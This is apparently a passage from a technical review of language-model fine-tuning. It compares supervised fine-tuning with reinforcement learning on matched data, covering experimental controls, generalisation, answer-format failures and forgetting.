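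Whether this helps depends on why the token is unlikely. It might be a mistake or something the student needs to learn, and as Xie and colleagues point out, the weight doesn't distinguish between the two. A crossed experiment could use one dataset with added errors and another with correct answers on subjects the student doesn't know. The weighted loss should do better on the first and worse on the second. Testing it only on the first would make it look like a general improvement.

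### Controls that cost little

An interaction shows that the data matter, but not which property of the data is responsible. Four inexpensive controls can narrow this down.

1. **A prompted base model.** Give the untuned model a few example exchanges and run the same test. This tests whether the base model could already do what the method seems to have taught it. Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples needs this comparison, since it took only about 94 small training steps and stayed close to its base. It also costs nothing to prompt the student from ordinary training for longer answers, as Jain and colleagues did.

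2. **A length-matched subset.** Sort the completions in both datasets into length bands and draw the same number from each band. If B's gain still differs between the datasets, the length of the training completions isn't the whole reason. The students' answers may still differ in length, so those lengths need reporting too.

3. **The same instructions answered by another source model.** This rules out differences in the subject or difficulty of the instructions. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca already form such a pair, so no one has to generate new data. If B helps with text-davinci-003's answers but not with GPT-4's, it probably compensates for weaknesses in the first set. The two sets differ in length and quality as well as source, so this control works best together with length matching.

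4. **Answers rewritten in one style.** Have a model rewrite the completions in both datasets, keeping the content but using the same tone and layout. If B's advantage disappears, it probably came from how the method handled differences in style. The rewriting model may also correct mistakes or add detail, so someone should compare a sample with the originals.

For a set of 1,000 examples, each of these controls takes much less work than building a new dataset. A method that passes one control may still fail another. Computing loss on instructions, for example, kept its advantage when answer lengths were similar, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it on the same instructions with answers from a second source model. NEFTune kept a clear gain on rewritten answers with Llama 2 7B but not with the other two base models, so it's also worth repeating the most informative control on a second base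 model.

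## Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on matched data

The methods in the previous section all train on a dataset that exists before training begins, so a researcher can compare two of them on the same completions. In reinforcement learning, the student produces the completions during training, so a comparison with SFT usually changes the data as well as the method.

Most of these comparisons use problems whose answers software can check. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, each step works like this:

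1. The student answers a problem several times, often eight.
2. Software gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software turns each reward into a weight by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely.

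If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

SFT differs from reinforcement learning in two ways. It in effect gives every completion a weight of 1, and it usually uses answers from another model or from people. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model in training or a close version of it.

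### The claim that SFT memorises

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). In one of its tasks, General Points, the model has to write a formula that equals 24, using each of four playing cards once. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. The study also includes a navigation task and covers both text and images. SFT worked well under the training rules but often failed under new ones. Reinforcement learning, which started from a model that had already been through SFT, improved results under both.

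Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the comparison but tested the student throughout SFT instead of only at the end. Its accuracy under the new rules rose early in SFT and then fell, even though its loss on held-out examples with the old rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded the early peak. It helped only when it started from intermediate checkpoints, where the student solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems.

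The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on worked reasoning. Its average score on six tests outside maths fell from an early peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6. The researchers found the peak from those same test scores, which a developer can't do when the conditions the model will face are unknown. But their results show that comparing reinforcement learning with a single late SFT checkpoint can make SFT look worse than it is.

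### When every example has the same prompt

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of SFT's failure to generalize to the prompts. It used General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", but some test prompts renamed them, for example using 1 for up. After SFT on the correct moves without reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the puzzles with renamed moves.

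The researchers tested whether the student had lost the ability to play or was ignoring the new names. They built an environment where the prompt asked for numbers but the software accepted only the old words. The student solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction. This fits the loss, because text that is identical in every example can't help predict how completions differ, so training doesn't teach the student to use it.

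Llama 3.1 8B did much the same on General Points, scoring 68% in the fake environment and 71% under the ordinary rules. But Qwen scored only 1% on that task in the fake environment, so the fixed prompt can't fully explain its failures there.

The researchers then varied the prompts by naming the four Sokoban moves with different random words in each example and defining those words in the prompt. Separately, they added worked reasoning to the completions. The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen2.5 7B solved.

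| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, one prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Moves only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Reasoning, one prompt | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied prompts fixed the renaming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, which also required worked reasoning. General Points gave a similar result. With varied prompts but no reasoning, Llama solved 64% of the problems when face cards counted as 5, but 10% when they counted as 12, a value they never had in training. With reasoning added, it solved 93% and 90%.

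These results don't show that SFT is generally better than reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs were probably weak baselines, since they began after only ten steps of SFT, and the Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The most successful SFT also depended on reinforcement learning, because its worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

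The experiment gives developers a reason to vary any part of the prompt that may change in use, such as the required output format. If every training prompt asks for the same format, the student may keep using it when a user asks for another.

### Matching the source and number of answers

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much the completions matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on 17,391 maths problems, with eight answers to each, then trained other copies of the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on answers to those problems.

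The answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the copy trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled each source up to 128 times per problem and kept one correct answer. This gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the reinforcement-trained copy. The researchers also made five mixtures of the two sets. They ran five maths tests and 12 tests of other reasoning, on subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics.

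| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Maths average | Other reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 50.3 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the reinforcement-trained copy's answers | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| SFT on 70% from the copy, 30% from Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 |

All the trained models did about equally well at maths. On the other tests, training on the stronger model's answers raised the base model's score by only about one point, compared with five for the copy's answers and six for the best mixture.

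These SFT runs had one answer per problem, while reinforcement learning had eight. Hou and colleagues therefore matched the data more closely in three ways:

- **By solvable problems.** The student trains on one correct answer to each problem that the model solved at least once during reinforcement learning. This gives about 10,000 examples.
- **By correct answers.** For each problem, the student gets as many correct answers as the model produced during reinforcement learning, or 39,623 in all.
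- **By total answers.** The dataset also includes 98,641 wrong answers, which brings the total to 138,264.

Using only solvable problems shrank the dataset but improved results outside maths. Matching the number of correct answers brought SFT close to reinforcement learning, and matching the total made their results equal, but only with the right source. The table shows averages on the 12 tests outside maths.

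| Source of the answers | One correct answer per problem | Total matched to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |

The additional answers added 5.0 points when they came from the copy but only 1.8 when they came from Qwen3-14B. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's answers was still seven points behind when it had as many answers as reinforcement learning, so the number of answers alone doesn't explain the difference.

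With the total matched, SFT on a mixture of 90% copy and 10% Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, compared with 43.8 for reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better. But each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the standard error of the 0.6 difference is about 0.6, even before accounting for variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5. These results support only the weaker claim that SFT can do as well as reinforcement learning.

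#### Why did wrong answers help?

About 71% of the answers in the largest dataset have a wrong final result. In Cho's experiments, false answers with faulty reasoning did serious damage, but most of the reasoning in this dataset's wrong answers seems to be sound. Two models checked samples of 10,000 wrong answers from each source and judged the steps right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones left the student's average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

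The number of different answers mattered more than the amount of training. Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers take nearly as much compute as one pass over all 138,264, but the student trained only on correct answers did worse outside maths.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more examples of rare ways to solve a problem. A model labelled the answers with 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and a method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Eight answers per problem from the copy covered 132 methods, compared with 101 for one answer per problem. However, a method reaches that threshold more easily in a dataset eight times as large, even if the mix of methods is the same.

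A more direct experiment removed the training answers that used rare methods. The student trained on the rest used those methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests, compared with 108 for a student trained on the ordinary data. This fits Zhang, Wu and Li's finding that varied reasoning traces help before reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show how much rare methods raise the overall score.

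The researchers also prove, for a one-layer model, that SFT learns a method well if that method makes up a large enough share of the data, and can fail if the share is very small. Sampling more answers from the same source gives more examples of a rare method but doesn't, on average, increase its share. So the proof supports including varied methods more clearly than it explains why a larger dataset helps.

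### Scores below chance

MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10% or a little more. The student trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Students trained on three of the mixtures scored between 0.7% and 3.8%, and scores on a related test, MMLU-Pro+, were just as low. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro without further training, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%.

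The student scored 1%, while random guessing would score about 10%. The scoring software probably found no readable choice in most of the answers, since the student could avoid the right option that consistently only if it could identify it. The training prompts asked for the final result in a box, and the test may expect another format. Long reasoning may also have reached the length limit before the student gave an answer.

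Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that the model still had the ability. In their set-up, Qwen2.5 7B scored 66% to 67% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on worked reasoning.

The two tests have a large effect on Hou and colleagues' comparison. The table shows the averages with and without them.

| Training | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
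| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the reinforcement-trained copy's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Without them, the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers falls from 8.9 points to 3.0. Its advantage over SFT on the 70/30 mixture almost disappears, even though the mixture has only one answer per problem.

Answer format could also account for much of the benefit of larger datasets. If the student trained on the copy's answers matched the reinforcement-trained model's scores on these two tests and its other scores stayed the same, its overall average would rise by 3.7 points. Training on the larger dataset raised that average by 5.0 points.

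An answer that software can't parse is a fault if other software has to use it. But changing the prompt or adding a few training examples might fix the format, while a failure to reason outside maths would be much harder to fix. Anyone running such a comparison should therefore report the share of answers that the software couldn't parse, and read some of them.

### What the student forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much of a model's earlier ability SFT and reinforcement learning each preserve. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated skills. Training harder can improve the new skill but weaken old ones, so they tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. At the same level of success on the new task, SFT lost much more of the earlier ability than reinforcement learning.

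The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence

$$
D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]
$$

where $x$ is an instruction from the new task, $p_0$ is the model before training and $p_\theta$ is the model after it. A developer can compute $D$ without knowing which old skills to test. In the language model experiments, a curve based on $D$ accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task it accounted for 96%, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for at most 58%.

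In the image task, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. The task helps show why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit with probability 0.2. Keeping only its correct answers raises the probability of "4" to 0.75 and of "2" to 0.25. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. An SFT dataset in which the answer is always "2" is just as accurate, but matching it gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$.

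(The divergence in this example runs in the opposite direction to $D$. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof also uses this direction, although $D$ predicted forgetting slightly better.)

The image task also shows that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning.

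Ordinary SFT doesn't penalise wrong answers, so they also tested whether doing so helps. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the student's own correct answers, freshly sampled at each step, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used outside answers and penalised wrong ones behaved more like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the student's own current answers.

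#### Are the student's own answers enough?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on correct answers from the student before training with SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average number of points two small instruction-tuned students lost on tests outside the target task.

| Student and target task | SFT on its own answers | SFT on Llama 3.3 70B's answers | Reinforcement learning |
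|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, factual knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, factual knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the student's own answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in three cases and more in the other three. Collecting the student's answers once, before training, is therefore not enough to reduce forgetting consistently. The student changes during training, but those answers come from the version that existed before it.

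Sampling new answers at the start of each pass helped much more. Chen and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of the three tasks. SFT on the new answers reached about the same accuracy on the target task as training on the larger model's answers, or better, with little or no forgetting. When a model was instead trained with SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run, it forgot only slightly more than with reinforcement learning and learned slightly less.

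The learning rate of $10^{-4}$ may have made SFT look worse on the small students, since it was about three times the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full fine-tuning. A lower rate reduced forgetting but also left the student less accurate on the target task, even with more passes. The larger students used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but some still forgot a great deal. When factual knowledge was the target, Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points on the other tests after SFT on the larger model's answers, and nothing after reinforcement learning.

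Some of this forgetting may again be a matter of format. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles. A score of zero suggests that the student no longer wrote ordinary replies, much like the model Hewitt and colleagues trained on chess games. It doesn't show that the student had lost the knowledge needed to write them.

The results also weaken the claim that KL divergence predicts forgetting in general. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues measured, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on factual questions, using the model's own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but caused more forgetting.

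### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

Two papers from October 2026 examine why correct answers from another model can do harm and how to change them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that style alone can cause forgetting in a simple classifier. The classifier can express each answer in several ways, just as "4" and "four" are both right answers to 2 + 2. It scores each expression by adding a score for its meaning to a score for its style, then chooses the expression with the highest total.

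Suppose the right answer to an old question is "yes", with a meaning score of 1, while "no" has a meaning score of 0. Training on a new task, even if every example in it is correct, then teaches the classifier to prefer one particular way of saying "no", which gets a style score of 1.5. If the best style score for any way of saying "yes" is 0.2, the classifier now answers "no", because the two scores add up to 1.5 for "no" and at most 1.2 for "yes".

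In the proof, reinforcement learning avoids this error because it rewards every correct expression equally. The proof assumes that the classifier starts with no preference between expressions, that the source's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, and that SFT doesn't run too long. A real language model starts with many stylistic preferences, so the result shows that this kind of forgetting is possible but not how common it is. The result is still a reason to test old skills after training on answers in a very uniform style, even if that style improves scores on the new task.

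Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, change the answers to suit the student before SFT. GRAPE chooses among existing answers, whereas their method rewrites an expert's answer step by step:

1. Start with the expert's answer.
2. Generate a new version that keeps the essential content. For a maths problem, it has to reach the right result. For a set of facts, a model checks that the facts are the same.
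3. Compare how probable the student finds the two versions, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each from the other.
4. Accept or reject the new version at random, with better odds for a more probable one, and repeat.

If the correction is neutral, the method always accepts a new version when the student assigns it twice the probability of the current one, and accepts it half the time when the student assigns it half the probability. In theory, enough repetitions give the same distribution as sampling the student many times and keeping only the acceptable answers. In practice, the method has the advantage that it can start from an expert's solution to a problem the student would almost never solve alone.

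On chemistry problems, SFT on the rewritten answers gave better accuracy and kept more of the student's earlier ability than SFT on the original answers. It also did better on both measures than self-distillation, in which the student learns from a copy of itself that is given the expert's answer. The researchers report that SFT on rewritten answers rivals reinforcement learning on several kinds of task.

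### Whether the data belong to the method

One reading of these studies is that the data explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' tests, SFT on the reinforcement-trained copy's answers, with a matched total, scored 43.7, while reinforcement learning scored 43.8. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT matched reinforcement learning in a similar setup and did better than it when trained on ideal labels. If SFT can do as well when trained on the right answers, its loss function can't be the main reason it often does worse.

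The other reading is that reinforcement learning's contribution is to produce those answers. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and they used records from that run to decide how many answers to include. Their SFT therefore still depended on reinforcement learning. It transferred the result to another copy of the model, and sampling the answers took additional compute.

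Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different questions. The first is about why a trained model behaves as it does, and the evidence suggests that the data explains this better than the training method. The second is about which method to choose, which also depends on the cost of producing the data. If a developer already has a fixed set of answers from another model, SFT on them may not match reinforcement learning, even though SFT on better-suited answers can.

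However, it may be possible to get suitable answers without full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues generate fresh answers at each pass, while Karan and colleagues rewrite answers. Both methods produce answers close to the student's own and then use ordinary SFT. Answers from a reinforcement-trained model may also be useful to more than one student. In Lin and colleagues' work, reasoning from Qwen3-8B was useful to both Qwen2.5 and Llama.

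In reinforcement learning, the student learns nothing from a problem it never solves. In Hou and colleagues' run, it never solved about 7,400 of the 17,391 problems. SFT can give the student an answer to learn from on these problems, but Hou and colleagues' SFT results outside maths were better when they left such problems out.

Hou and colleagues' experiment doesn't include a useful comparison with SFT on the same number of correct answers sampled from the base model before any reinforcement learning. If that run scored close to 43.7, the benefit would come mainly from familiar answers. If it scored well below, reinforcement learning must have improved the answers themselves. A second run, with new answers sampled from the student at each pass, would show how much depends on updating the answers as the student changes. A fair comparison should count all the compute each method uses, including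 sampling and any earlier reinforcement learning that produced the answers.
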